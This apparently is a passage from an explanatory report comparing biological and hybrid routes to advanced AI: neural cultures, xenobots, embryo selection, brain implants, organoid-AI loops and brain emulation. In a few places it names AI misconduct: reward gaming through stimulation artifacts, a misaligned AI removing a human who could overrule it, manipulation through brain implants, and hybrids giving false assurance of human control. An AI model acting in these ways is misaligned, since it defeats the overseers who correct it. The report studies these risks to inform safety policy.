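Cultured neurons may have an advantage in learning from little data. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* compared the Pong cultures with standard reinforcement learning programs. The neurons did better when each program got only as much practice as a culture could get in real time. This limit favors the neurons, since a computer can play thousands of simulated games in the time a culture plays a few. The advantage could matter for problems that have little data and can't be simulated, which is the market the head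 of Cortical Labs now describes. However, the comparison did not include large trained models, which can often learn a new task from a few examples.

Given these results, cultured neurons are very unlikely to become advanced AI before trained models do. The Singapore rack has at most 0.02% as many neurons as a human brain, spread over 20 separate dishes, while trained models already do professional work.

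### Could the tissue suffer?

The main near-term risk from cultured neurons may be harm to the neurons themselves. An organoid would be sentient, in the sense that matters morally, if it could have experiences that feel good or bad. Damaging a sentient organoid or subjecting it to noise for months could be cruel.

There are good reasons to doubt that current organoids are sentient. A piece of cortical tissue has no pain receptors and no body to protect, and it lacks most of the structures that neuroscientists associate with consciousness. Adaptive behavior is not enough to show sentience, since bacteria swim away from poisons and are not generally thought to feel pain. The human origin of the cells is not enough either, because an organoid made from them does not have a human brain's structure or a human life.

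Small size is a less convincing argument against sentience. A mouse has over a thousand times as many neurons as a typical organoid, but many scientists take the possibility of bee sentience seriously, and a honeybee has only about a million neurons, not many more than a CL1 with 800,000. However, the human cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons and seems to contribute little to consciousness, so having many neurons is probably not enough to make a system conscious.

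Measuring sentience directly would be better, but nobody has a reliable test. Andrea Lavazza and Marcello Massimini proposed adapting for organoids a test that doctors use on brain-injured patients who cannot communicate. Doctors stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex its response is. They can check the test on healthy people, who can report whether they were awake. Organoids cannot report anything, so a high score might mean that the tissue is conscious or only that it produces complicated signals. Scientists also have more than twenty theories of consciousness, and a signal that counts as evidence under one may not count under another.

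Some ethicists want researchers to treat human brain organoids as conscious until they know more. Others, including Jonathan Birch and Heather Browning, prefer protections that grow with the strength of the evidence and the severity of the possible harm. Organoids help scientists study diseases that animals do not get in the same form, so a strict rule to protect tissue that is probably not suffering could delay treatments for patients whose suffering is certain.

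The graduated approach seems best for now, partly because the facts are changing. In 2025, the neuroscientist Sergiu Pasca's laboratory at Stanford joined four organoids into a model of the pathway that carries pain signals from the skin to the cortex. The model contained about four million cells and responded to the chemical that makes chili peppers hot. Pasca did not think it felt pain, but the argument that organoids cannot feel pain because they lack pain receptors no longer applies to all of them. *When sentience becomes a moving target* (Lavazza, 2026) discusses an even harder case, in which the human tissue is part of an animal with senses and a body. Kaganovsky and colleagues modified mice so that much of the cortex did not develop, then put human organoids in the empty space.

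Supporters of computing with living neural tissue want the tissue to be larger, live longer, respond to feedback and have a more brain-like structure, but each of these changes also makes sentience more plausible. The usual training method relies on stimulation that the tissue changes its behavior to avoid. If a culture became able to feel, that stimulation might be unpleasant, and a company could be applying it in thousands of dishes around the clock.

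Oversight is at an early stage. Dana Foundation's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) describes a meeting of seventy scientists, ethicists, patient advocates and others in California in November 2025. In Britain, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics will lead a group writing guidance on good practice. The guidance could apply stricter rules once tissue passes a set threshold, such as a working connection between the cortex and the thalamus, which relays sensory signals. It should also cover companies that rent out neurons, since a medical research code might not apply to them.

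### Engineered organisms

Some biologists build living machines without copying a brain. The simplest of these are cells modified to perform logic. Ángel Goñi-Moreno, whom Scientific American interviewed, studies cells that reproduce the memory and logic gates of a computer. He looks for tasks that these cells can do better than silicon computers, such as responding to the cells' surroundings.

Biobots are small mobile structures that researchers make from many cells. Kriegman and colleagues made the best-known kind, xenobots, from frog cells in 2020. A computer program simulated thousands of body shapes that combined passive skin cells with heart muscle cells, which contract. The researchers then built the most promising shapes by hand under a microscope. These xenobots were less than a millimeter wide and lived for about a week on the nutrients already in their cells. Later xenobots assembled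 themselves from skin cells and swam with tiny beating hairs. Michael Levin's laboratory at Tufts University, which helped create the xenobots, also made "anthrobots" from human airway cells. Some anthrobots helped close a scratch in a layer of neurons.

Biobots show a little agency in Hossaini's sense. They move without outside control and can repair themselves after a cut. Most have no neurons, and their movements come from their shape and the activity of their cells, with no sign of planning. Levin's group has added developing nerve cells to frog biobots, which changed how they moved. The cells formed networks, but there is no evidence that these networks solve the kinds of problems that matter for advanced AI.

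In 2021, Kriegman and colleagues reported that xenobots could also reproduce. In a dish with tens of thousands of loose frog stem cells, moving xenobots pushed some of the cells into piles, and large enough piles developed into new swimming xenobots. Ordinary spherical xenobots reproduced for at most two rounds. Xenobots with a Pac-Man-like shape generated by a computer program gathered cells better and reproduced for up to four.

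These xenobots could not reproduce in a pond, because they depended on people to supply the stem cells. They also could not feed themselves. But the experiment helps explain why reproduction is dangerous in a different way from intelligence. If each organism leaves R successors on average, the size of generation n is

**Nₙ = N₀ × Rⁿ**

If escaped organisms leave an average of 0.5 offspring each (R = 0.5), a thousand of them fall to about one after ten generations. If R = 2, they grow to about a million. An intelligent system does harm by choosing effective actions, so people can try to change its goals or block its plans. A self-reproducing organism needs only food and an R above 1 to spread. It has no plan to block, and nobody can negotiate with it or recall it once it has spread.

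Mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life, are a more worrying example than biobots. They could cause a catastrophe without any intelligence. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognize such bacteria, which could then kill people, animals and plants on a huge scale. Nobody has made one. The scientists thought doing so would take at least a decade and recommended against trying.

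Hossaini proposed limits on machines gathering their own energy. He had mostly software in mind, but the limits suit engineered organisms better. A laboratory can check whether a biobot feeds itself and whether it reproduces, and a rule could forbid combining the two abilities outside secure containment. The rule would need exceptions for ordinary engineered microbes, which do both. Most of this work belongs to biosecurity, however, because an organism can be extremely dangerous without being a route to advanced AI.

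### Choosing and editing embryos

Human enhancement starts with a brain that already works. In embryo selection, a clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilization, takes a few cells from each and reads their DNA. A program then scores each embryo's predicted intelligence by adding up the small estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants, and the parents can choose the embryo with the highest score.

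Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the possible gains in a 2014 paper, *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*. Their figures match the formula

**gain in IQ points = i × 15 × √(s / 2)**

Here i is the number of standard deviations by which the best embryo in a group tends to exceed the average, about 1.5 for a group of ten. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, and s is the share of the variation in intelligence that the score predicts. The formula divides s by two because genetic variation among siblings is only about half that in the whole population. Shulman and Bostrom's figures correspond to s = 0.5. The other columns apply the same formula to weaker scores.

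| Embryos to choose from | Shulman and Bostrom (s = 0.5) | s = 0.10 | s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 10.9 | 7.7 |

Increasing the number of embryos from 10 to 100 adds less than replacing a weak score with a strong one. Results at real clinics would fall near the top of the table, since many couples get fewer than ten usable embryos and some of those will not lead to a birth.

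Scores are still much weaker than Shulman and Bostrom assumed. Lee and colleagues (2018) used the DNA of 1.1 million people to build scores that predicted 7% to 10% of the variation in cognitive test results. Even that overstates their value to parents, because scores predict differences between siblings less well. People with high scores often had parents who gave them educational advantages as well as genes, but all of one couple's embryos would grow up in the same home. Karavani and colleagues (2019) put the realistic gain at about 2.5 points. In 2025 Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening, reported a score that predicted about a sixth of the variation. The formula would then give a gain of six or seven points from ten embryos, if the score works as well between siblings. Most scores are also less accurate for people without European ancestry, because most of the data come from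 Europeans.

Larger gains would require iterated embryo selection. Scientists would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos in each round could add up to 65 IQ points after five rounds and up to 130 after ten, though they expected diminishing returns. Researchers have made eggs and sperm from stem cells in mice, but human use would need long safety trials. The higher estimates are very uncertain because they apply genetic scores derived from ordinary people to combinations of genes that no person has ever had.

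Gene editing could change an embryo instead of choosing among several, but intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. If each edit added 0.3 IQ points, a high figure for a common variant, 30 successful edits would add nine points. Many variants in a polygenic score are only markers that sit near the variant with the real effect, so editing them would do nothing. Each edit could also damage other DNA or reach only some of the embryo's cells. In 2018, He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies. He had tried to change a single gene, but some of the cells had different changes from the ones he intended. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

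Any of these methods takes a generation to have an effect. Many forecasters expect advanced AI by 2040, when a child conceived in 2027 would be about 12. In a 2023 LessWrong post, GeneSmith proposed editing the brain cells of adults to avoid this wait. But many of the relevant variants probably act while the brain is developing, and nobody can yet make hundreds of edits in most of a living person's neurons. Brain implants could also work faster, but joining a brain to a machine raises separate problems.

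### Would more capable people handle AI better?

People who fund this work hope that enhanced researchers could solve problems that no one else can, such as how to align a system more intelligent than its makers. A small rise in average IQ can greatly increase the share of people with very high scores. About 14 in 10,000 people have an IQ above 145. If selection raised the average by 3.6 points, about 30 in 10,000 selected children would score above 145. With a gain of 11.5 points, about 130 would.

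An extra hundred brilliant people could matter in a small field. But they would be free to choose their careers, and some might build more powerful AI instead of making it safer. Intelligence also does not ensure good judgment or concern for others. The hope that they would make AI safer is most plausible if governments slow AI for decades, because otherwise the children will grow up too late to help.

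The most predictable objection is that selection would increase inequality. It is expensive, so rich families would use it first, and their children already have other advantages. Public funding could spread access within a country, as it does for some fertility treatment, but it would not help people in poorer countries. A gain of three points would probably matter less than existing differences in schooling, but gains of 50 points could create a lasting elite.

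Even without a law, social pressure could coerce parents into using selection. If most of their neighbors used it, parents who objected might feel that refusing would harm their child. A government could go further and pressure people to have the children it wanted. In the twentieth century, officials forcibly sterilized people in the name of better heredity. A state or company might also select for obedience as well as ability. Protecting the right to refuse could reduce these dangers, but that protection would be weakest in the countries most likely to abuse the technology.

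The medical risks fall on a child who did not agree to them. Genetic variants often affect several traits, and some of those linked with more education are also linked with a higher risk of bipolar disorder. Clinics can screen for known diseases at the same time, which could leave a selected child healthier overall. Editing is riskier than selection because it can create a combination of errors that neither parent carries. The child could also pass these errors on.

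### Comparing the three routes

Of the three routes, human enhancement would take the longest but has the best chance of eventually exceeding today's most skilled people, because it needs no new theory of how to build a mind. Enhanced humans could not copy themselves and would still depend on other people, so they are much less likely than trained models to escape control suddenly. Cultured neural tissue would need major advances in size and organization before it could threaten anyone. Engineered organisms could do the most harm soonest, but almost none of that harm would come from advanced intelligence.

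| Route | Plausibility as the first advanced AI | Main danger | What effort could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultured neurons | Very low: small, hard to connect and not copyable | Suffering in the tissue, if it becomes sentient | High: few companies and laboratories, and rules could come before large-scale use |
| Engineered organisms | Close to zero | Uncontrolled reproduction, especially of new microbes | High before anyone builds them; low after they spread |
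| Enhanced human minds | Very low before 2050; higher later if large gains prove possible | Inequality, coercion and medical harm; misuse of greater ability | Moderate: clinics are easy to regulate, but patients can travel |

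## Hybrids of brains and machines

Researchers can test whether living neurons and a digital model both contribute to an ability by removing each one separately and checking whether the ability survives. In a true hybrid, it disappears in both cases.

### Three systems put to the test

A paralyzed person with a brain implant can move a cursor by imagining a movement. Cursor control passes the test because it needs both the person's intention and the software that decodes it. But even with the implant off, the person can still decide where the cursor should go. The relevant ability for advanced AI is thinking, and most of today's implants fail the test for thinking, although software that predicts the user's next word already does a little of it.

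A person directing AI agents fails the test, as does a person using a chatbot, because the person and the AI can each work without the other. The best agents already complete, on their own, about two-fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

The organoid that helped to identify speakers is harder to judge. Its electrical activity doesn't identify a speaker without the trained program, but the program might still recognize some voices without the organoid. Harris, McGivern and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating neural organoids and AI*, recommend checking which part has learned by running the same AI model on different organoids and the same organoid with different models. The AI learns much faster than the tissue, so people can easily credit the organoid with something that only the AI learned.

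### What brain implants can do now

A recording implant picks up the firing of nearby neurons. Software learns which firing patterns go with which intended movements and turns those patterns into commands for a computer or robotic arm. Other implants send electrical pulses into the brain. Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease is one example, but it changes the activity of a whole region and does not deliver a message.

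Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, makes the best-known recording implant. It has 1,024 electrodes on up to 128 threads, according to Basenor's *Neuralink Shows Trial Participants Driving Wheelchairs With Their Minds*, a retailer's blog post. That is one electrode for every 84 million neurons in the brain. The post also gives a count of 26 patients by June 2026. In November, Neuralink put the number of participants at more than 30, according to Silverman's Newsweek article *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Surgeons in London operated on seven of them in late 2025, according to UCLH (2026), the hospital group that treated them.

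Neuralink's brain implant is still experimental. Dent (2026) reports in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* that US regulators have allowed the company to start a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. ALS gradually destroys the nerve cells that control movement, so these patients have much to gain.

Researchers measure communication in bits per second, where one bit can specify a choice between two equally likely options. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), an enthusiast site's account of Neuralink's own figures, reports over 10 bits a second for one participant's cursor control, compared with 8 to 10 for a typical able-bodied person using a mouse. Participants have also typed 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, and Neuralink is aiming for 140. Another implant maker,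 Paradromics, advertises a platform that can transfer over 200 bits a second, but this figure is for the equipment, not for a patient's communication.

Future implants may use living cells to connect to the brain. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a design in which neurons grown outside the body sit on the surface of the cortex and grow into it. A camera or electrodes would record the new cells' activity, and light would stimulate them. This could avoid pushing wires into the brain, which displaces tissue, but a patent does not show that the design works.

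### Why Bostrom doubted this route

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that brain implants were unlikely to produce a superintelligence. Surgery can cause infection, bleeding and cognitive decline. He cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than other patients on verbal fluency, attention and memory. Severely disabled people may accept such risks, but healthy people would want a large benefit.

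He also thought that healthy people could get most of the benefit without surgery. The retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and the visual cortex is very good at extracting meaning from them. Sending in more data would not help unless the rest of the brain could process it faster. Improving all the parts of the brain involved would require what he called a "whole brain prosthesis", which would itself be a human-level AI and would not need to be implanted.

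His medical objection may weaken as implants improve, and treatments for patients could gradually lead to products for healthy people. The objection about processing does not depend on surgery, and the evidence for it has strengthened.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people think and act at about 10 bits a second. They count only differences that matter to a task, so pressing the wrong key counts but pressing the right key harder does not. A fast typist produces two words a second, and English carries only about one bit per character because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before:

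**2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second**

Slow fingers do not seem to be the main cause. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder needed about 5.5 seconds to memorize an arrangement containing 65 bits of information, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorized a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second.

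Zheng and Meister also list higher estimates, of 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 39 for speech. The speech figure takes little account of listeners' ability to guess what comes next. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to measure how surprising each word was in context and found an average of 13 bits a second in English conversation. Angle, writing for Paradromics in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, accepts a limit below 50 bits a second, although his company would benefit from a higher one.

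The limit may apply only to deliberate thought. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's objection that the unconscious control of movement handles far more information. This matters more for moving a robotic arm gracefully than for reasoning alongside an AI, because reasoning is mostly deliberate.

Typing at 40 words a minute carries 3.3 bits a second by Zheng and Meister's formula. Cursor tests give higher figures because they usually treat every target as equally likely. Neuralink's goal of 140 words a minute would carry about 12 bits a second, so implants could soon match natural speech. That would transform a paralyzed person's life but offer very little to a healthy person such as Musk, who Zheng and Meister suggest could use a telephone instead.

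*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains why extra electrodes bring smaller and smaller gains. More electrodes record more signals, which helps software distinguish more brain states and make fewer mistakes. But detecting a brain state doesn't show what the user wants to send. A word can be active in someone's brain because they are about to say it, are reading it, or have decided to keep it to themselves. The user has to choose and confirm what to send, which takes time however good the electrodes are. Jiang notes that all existing measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so they don't rule out a faster inner stream of thought.

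Skills are also hard to write into the brain. Playing the piano depends on the pianist's own hands, muscles, hearing and practice at correcting errors, so a copy of one pianist's brain activity would not fit another person's body. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up learning but is unlikely to replace it. He leaves open whether an implant could write purely factual knowledge into the brain.

A faster connection also saves only the time that people spend communicating. If that is a fraction f of their work, and an implant makes it s times faster, then

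**overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)**

Someone who spends a fifth of the day giving instructions to a computer would work 1.22 times as fast if the connection were ten times faster. Even an instant connection would only raise this to 1.25, because the reading, thinking and deciding that fill the rest of the day would take just as long.

### Keeping up with AI by merging

Musk has a larger goal for implants than treating paralysis. In a 2016 interview quoted in *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, he said that if anyone who wanted to could merge with AI, nobody would have to fear an evil AI dictator, "because we are the AI collectively". Vance asks in *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine cover story, whether Neuralink's first patient foreshadows a future in which humans and machines become one.

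Bashkansky (2026) describes a version without surgery in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*. She left OpenAI for Conduit, a startup that trains models to turn brain signals recorded from outside the skull into text. In a scene she imagines for 2027, she wears a headband and reviews a coding agent's results. Every ten seconds, software guesses what she wants and sends the agent an instruction. She presents this as an optimistic prediction, not something Conduit can already do.

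In chess, a person and a program working together could once beat the best programs playing alone, but the programs improved until a human partner added little. niplav makes a similar argument about people working with AI in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*. While the AI is weaker than the person, it limits what the pair can do. Once the AI is better at most of the work, the person becomes the bottleneck, and teams that drop the person outperform those that don't.

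niplav also points out that an implant multiplies human ability by a fixed amount while AI keeps improving. If implants made people ten times as effective, and AI doubled in ability every six months, AI would cancel the gain in about 20 months. These numbers are invented, and nothing suggests that implants could make healthy people ten times as effective. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, expects enhancement to keep people level with advanced AI for no more than a few weeks or months. After that, he writes, a human-AI cyborg would basically be an AI system.

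By the same numbers, the person could direct little of such a system. At 10 bits a second, someone who gave instructions for eight hours without a pause would produce 288,000 bits. Divided among 1,000 agents, that is 288 bits each, or about 58 words a day. Reading would also limit the person, since a 100,000-word book contains about 500,000 bits and takes at least three hours to read, while today's models can read several such books in seconds.

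A person can still exert a lot of control over an agent with a few bits. One bit is enough to stop it, and a short instruction to a well-aligned agent can achieve a great deal. Knowing when to stop it is difficult because that requires understanding what it is doing. Developers already have this alignment problem with trained models, and moving the controls into someone's head does not solve it. People can work safely with an aligned digital system through a keyboard, while merging with a misaligned one gives it a direct connection to a human brain.

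Supporters could reply that merging would help align the AI in the first place. niplav considers several ways it might do so. A person could rate possible outcomes through an implant, and the AI could pursue the highest-rated ones. People could also do the long-term planning while the AI handles the short-term steps. This would be a real hybrid, since neither part could do the job alone, and it would keep the most dangerous decisions in human hands. But its owner would have a strong incentive to replace the slow human planner with a faster digital one, and a misaligned AI would have a reason to get rid of anyone who could overrule it.

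Brain recordings could give developers more information about what people want, without merging brains and machines. But a flash of desire or disgust can differ from a considered judgment, so an AI trained on raw reactions might learn to satisfy impulses that its users would reject on reflection. niplav became somewhat more positive about implants after collecting the arguments, but still ranks them well below research on the inner workings of AI models.

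Shulman suggests that if implants could reveal whether someone was lying, American and Chinese leaders might be able to prove that they meant to keep an AI treaty. This use is more modest because the device would only have to read the brain, not make anyone more intelligent. However, it would have to be very hard to fool, and leaders might refuse to let a rival's engineers near their brains.

### Organoids joined to AI

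Harris and colleagues describe several ways of combining AI with neural organoids. The risks and safeguards in the table come from their article, and the second column shows how the definition of a hybrid applies to each combination.

| What the AI does | Hybrid? | Main risk | Suggested safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans experiments | No | Wrong or biased steps | Sources and human approval for each step |
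| Suggests drugs to test on organoids | No | Imitations of existing drugs; false positives | Validation standards set in advance |
| Analyzes data from organoids | No | Mislabeled samples; privacy disputes | Representative data; permission to answer "I don't know" |
| Stimulates an organoid without feedback | No | Unsafe timing or doses | Fixed limits, automatic shutoffs and logs |
| Stimulates an organoid and responds to its activity | Possibly | Gaming the measure of success | Several measures; filters for false signals |
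| Helps doctors choose treatments | No | Misdiagnosis; overreliance; unclear liability | Validated models; a doctor who stays involved |

Only the system that responds to the organoid's activity forms the kind of loop a hybrid needs. Harris and colleagues describe how such a loop could go wrong. A pulse of stimulation leaves an electrical trace that resembles a large signal from a neuron, so an AI rewarded for making neurons fire could keep sending pulses and be rewarded for the traces instead. The tissue would learn nothing, and the constant stimulation might damage it or cause seizures. They consider this behavior plausible but say it has not yet been seen in such systems.

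They rate consciousness lower because people have speculated about it without evidence for or against it. They think it gets too much attention because companies and journalists exaggerate, a conscious "mini-brain" is easy to imagine, and fears about AI carry over into debates about organoids. The topic has clearly been given priority because it stands out, but the low rating does not mean that the tissue can never feel anything.

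Some people worried about AI argue that connecting organoids to computers is the fastest route to advanced AI. They want laws, funding rules or ethical guidelines to restrict the research, both to prevent suffering and to slow AI development. They point to neurons that played Pong and to human organoids that influenced the behavior of rats. Neither result shows much about how quickly this route would lead to advanced AI. The Pong cultures were barely better than the controls, and the organoids in the rats were part of a living brain, not a computer.

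For this route to win, three things have to happen. The tissue must add an important ability that software lacks, engineers must build a connection good enough to use that ability, and trained models must not reach the goal alone in the meantime. With generous invented chances of 10%, 20% and 10%, each taking the earlier ones into account, the result is

**0.10 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.002**

or 0.2%. If a ban would delay advanced AI by five years in that case and have no effect otherwise, it would delay it by less than four days on average. Five years is itself generous, since trained models would probably not be far behind.

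AI will probably speed up software research more than organoid research, because a new program can run immediately while an organoid takes months to grow. Even if a hybrid came first, it would be harder to copy or hide than a purely digital system, as long as it depended on its living tissue.

Restricting the research would be fairly easy because only a few laboratories do it, which may be part of the appeal. But tractability cannot make up for such a small p, and a broad ban could delay treatments for brain disease. The possibility that the tissue can suffer may alone justify some limits. Campaigners who use this concern mainly to slow AI could damage trust in both causes.

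### A favorable verdict on combining the two

Kenta Kitamura's 2025 paper, *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, compares ways for people to keep up with AI. One adds a computer to the brain through an implant, another adds an organoid, and the last adds both. The paper rates them in words:

| Addition | Processing capacity | Risk to identity | Capacity for authentic consent |
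|---|---|---|---|
| None | Limited | None | Limited |
| Implant | Unlimited | None | Limited |
| Organoid | Unlimited | Uncontrolled | Unlimited |
| Both | Unlimited | Controlled | Unlimited |

Kitamura derives these ratings from a few assumptions, not from experiments or surveys. One is that processing capacity is the sum of the parts, and that engineers can enlarge each added part without limit. Another is that risk to identity, meaning the chance that users stop being the same person, is zero without an organoid and rises with the organoid's size. The last is that consent is authentic only if living tissue does the essential thinking.

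The combination looks best because the computer supplies some of the extra capacity, so the organoid can be smaller. Suppose a natural brain has a capacity of 1 and the user needs 100. An organoid alone would have to supply the other 99. If a computer supplied half of that, the organoid would have to supply only 49.5, and the risk to identity would be lower.

This advantage disappears if consent also has to scale with the system's capacity. If understanding the decisions of a system with a capacity of 100 takes 100 units of living tissue, the organoid again has to supply 99, and the risk to identity is as high as it would be without the computer. The combination cannot have both a small organoid and unlimited consent, so the favorable verdict is weak even if every assumption is true.

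The assumptions are doubtful too. Adding tissue may not add ability, just as adding people to a committee may not improve its decisions. The paper assumes that only the brain's total capacity limits the flow of information between brain and computer, although people seem to think deliberately at about 10 bits a second. It also assumes that AI improves exponentially. If AI started level with humans and doubled in capacity every year, a user who relied on organoids would need 1,023 extra brains' worth of tissue to keep up after ten years. Kitamura acknowledges that the analysis leaves out how quickly the technologies can develop, which may be the biggest obstacle.

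### Risks that hybrids add

A hybrid has most of the dangers of its digital part, and including a person or living tissue in the system creates new ones.

An implant that writes to the brain could let an attacker, or a misaligned AI, influence someone without persuading them. People have some natural defenses against manipulative speech, but niplav doubts that the brain has any against manipulation of its neurons. Implants that can only read avoid this danger. Engineers can build them with no circuit for stimulation, which is a stronger protection than a software setting that disables stimulation. Read-only implants still threaten privacy, and Jiang expects better recordings to reveal fatigue, emotions and words the user has chosen not to say.

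Users could also lose control gradually. Software that predicts what someone wants saves effort, but each prediction it acts on is a choice the user did not make. In Bashkansky's scene, she makes coffee and briefly thinks about a lunch the next day, and the agent updates a chart she never asked it to change. Software that sent an instruction every ten seconds for eight hours and misread 5% of them would send 144 unwanted instructions a day. Asking for confirmation would catch many of these but give up much of the speed. A sensible compromise is to require confirmation only for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments or messages to other people.

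Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. If a brain-controlled wheelchair hits someone, the user may have intended the movement, imagined it and then changed their mind, or intended something else that the software misread. The company might blame the user's signals while the user blames the company's software update. Harris and colleagues raise the same problem for medical systems that use organoids, where a doctor, laboratory or software supplier could each be at fault. Separate records of the brain signal, the software's interpretation and the user's confirmation would help investigators, but they would also contain very private information.

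The most serious risk for AI safety is false assurance. A company could describe its system as under human control because a person's brain is part of it, even if that person understands almost nothing the AI does. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 important decisions a day, ten of them harmful, and the person has time to check 50 at random. On average, they will see only one of the 20 harmful decisions it makes every two days. They may also stop checking carefully if the AI is usually right. Researchers have observed this habit, called automation bias, among doctors.

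Regulators could measure how much control the person has by secretly planting harmful decisions and counting how many the person stops. If the number stopped barely changes when the person is absent, regulators should treat the system as an ordinary AI and apply the same tests and limits.

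## Does it matter which route comes first

The formula V = p × c × t scores each route by the danger it would pose if it arrived first, but the first arrival would also change the danger from later ones. For example, emulated people might help programmers build a safer AI, or they might build a dangerous one sooner. A fairly safe route can therefore deserve attention because of its effect on a riskier one, which ranking the routes one at a time leaves out.

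Sometimes the order makes no difference to how hard the problem is. If cultured neurons somehow became advanced AI first, for example, that would delay the danger from trained models but would not make those models any easier to align.

### Differential technological development

In 2002, Bostrom suggested that people who worry about dangerous technologies should try to change the order in which technologies arrive, by advancing protective ones and slowing dangerous ones where possible. He called this differential technological development. For example, a government that expects someone to eventually engineer a deadly virus can save many lives by having a vaccine ready first.

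The principle is harder to apply when several technologies need the same inputs. Eth points out that computing hardware is the only major input that AI built from scratch, brain-inspired AI and emulation all need directly. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought faster hardware progress was probably bad. With plenty of computing power, developers can build an AI they understand less well, and small, careless teams can compete with large ones. Eth sees a possible benefit in faster hardware progress, because a shortage of computing power might rule out emulation while leaving enough for brain-inspired AI.

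Eth would rather speed up protection than slow anything down. Besides the reasons described earlier, he warns that people with a stake in AI would resist a slowdown, that researchers might start to dismiss all talk of safety as alarmist, and that some work could continue in secret.

### Bostrom on emulation first

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered whether people should want emulation to arrive before other kinds of AI. He discussed three possible benefits and had doubts about each. First, emulations might be easier to understand because people know how human minds behave, but people know much less about modified minds, and programmers could design an AI to be easy to understand. Second, emulations might have human values, subject to the doubts about accuracy and human nature described earlier. Third, the change might be slower, because emulations could be faster and more numerous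 than people without being much more intelligent. This would give people more time to react, but it would also make it more likely that several rival powers emerged, which Bostrom thought would be bad.

*Superintelligence 27* adds that emulation might instead arrive abruptly if a copy lacking one essential process were useless until researchers added that process.

Bostrom expected AI without the brain's limits to overtake emulations eventually. So even if emulations came first and arrived safely, the world would still face a second dangerous transition when this more powerful AI arrived. If AI came first, the world would go through only one such transition, because a safe AI more powerful than any emulation could handle the dangers of emulation later.

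Bostrom also gave reasons why emulations might make the second transition safer. The new AI would have less of an advantage over emulations that were already fast and numerous, and a smaller gap in ability should make it easier to control. The group that built the first emulations might also be far enough ahead of its rivals to develop AI without interference. He concluded that emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on total risk was unclear. Eth reads him as leaning toward AI first.

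Bostrom listed conditions that would strengthen the case for promoting emulation. The table adds a likely reason for each and how it looks in late 2026.

| Condition | Why it favors emulation | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People probably cannot solve the problem of controlling AI by themselves | Emulated people could help | Plausible, since alignment methods remain unreliable |
| Brain-inspired AI, a second transition and rival powers are not major worries | These are the main side effects of promoting emulation | Disputed |
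| Emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time | A modest push could change the order | Very unlikely |
| Superintelligence should arrive neither very early nor very late | Waiting for emulation rules out the earliest dates, and working emulations would speed up later research | Depends on a person's values |

The timing condition is the most problematic. If trained models will arrive decades before emulation, even someone who accepts all the other conditions has little reason to promote emulation.

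### Eth's case for emulation first

Eth agrees with Bostrom that AI built from scratch could become more powerful than emulations, and he expects the second transition to be more dangerous than the first. But he draws the opposite conclusion, because if most of the danger comes later, the most important thing about emulations is how they would affect that danger.

He thinks the first step would be fairly safe. An emulation would join a world that already has billions of minds as intelligent as its own, none of which has managed to take over. Psychologists and psychiatrists could check it for antisocial tendencies using the methods they already use on people. It might try to improve its own code, but the brain's messy structure would slow it down and give people time to stop it.

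Emulated people could then work on the next kind of AI. Eth expects the public to insist on uploading intelligent and ethical people, at least while the technology is new. These emulations could think faster than other people and modify themselves, though each change would risk altering their values. They could also give an AI far more feedback about what humans want. An emulation could do almost three years of a person's work in a day at Hanson's 1,000 times human speed, but only five days' work at the 2026 memo's five times.

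Eth argues that emulations would also make it easier to merge minds with AI, because engineers could connect software to a virtual brain without surgery and a fast emulation could better keep up with the AI.

Eth also argues that if a team of fast, capable emulations could not build a safe AI, ordinary humans would be even less likely to succeed. This is reasonable as a claim about skill, but companies could also use emulations to build powerful AI sooner. Suppose safety research needs 20 more years and dangerous AI is 10 years away. If emulations make both kinds of work ten times as fast, the safety research takes two years and the dangerous AI arrives in one. The research still finishes too late, and governments working at human speed have nine fewer years to respond. Emulations help only if they speed up safety research more than they speed up work on dangerous AI, or if they persuade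 people to wait.

### Would competition select the wrong people?

The main objection to Eth's argument is that perhaps nobody would choose emulations for their ethics. In Hanson's scenario, employers choose and adjust them for profit. Eth accepts that the pressure for profit would probably be stronger than the public's wish to upload good people.

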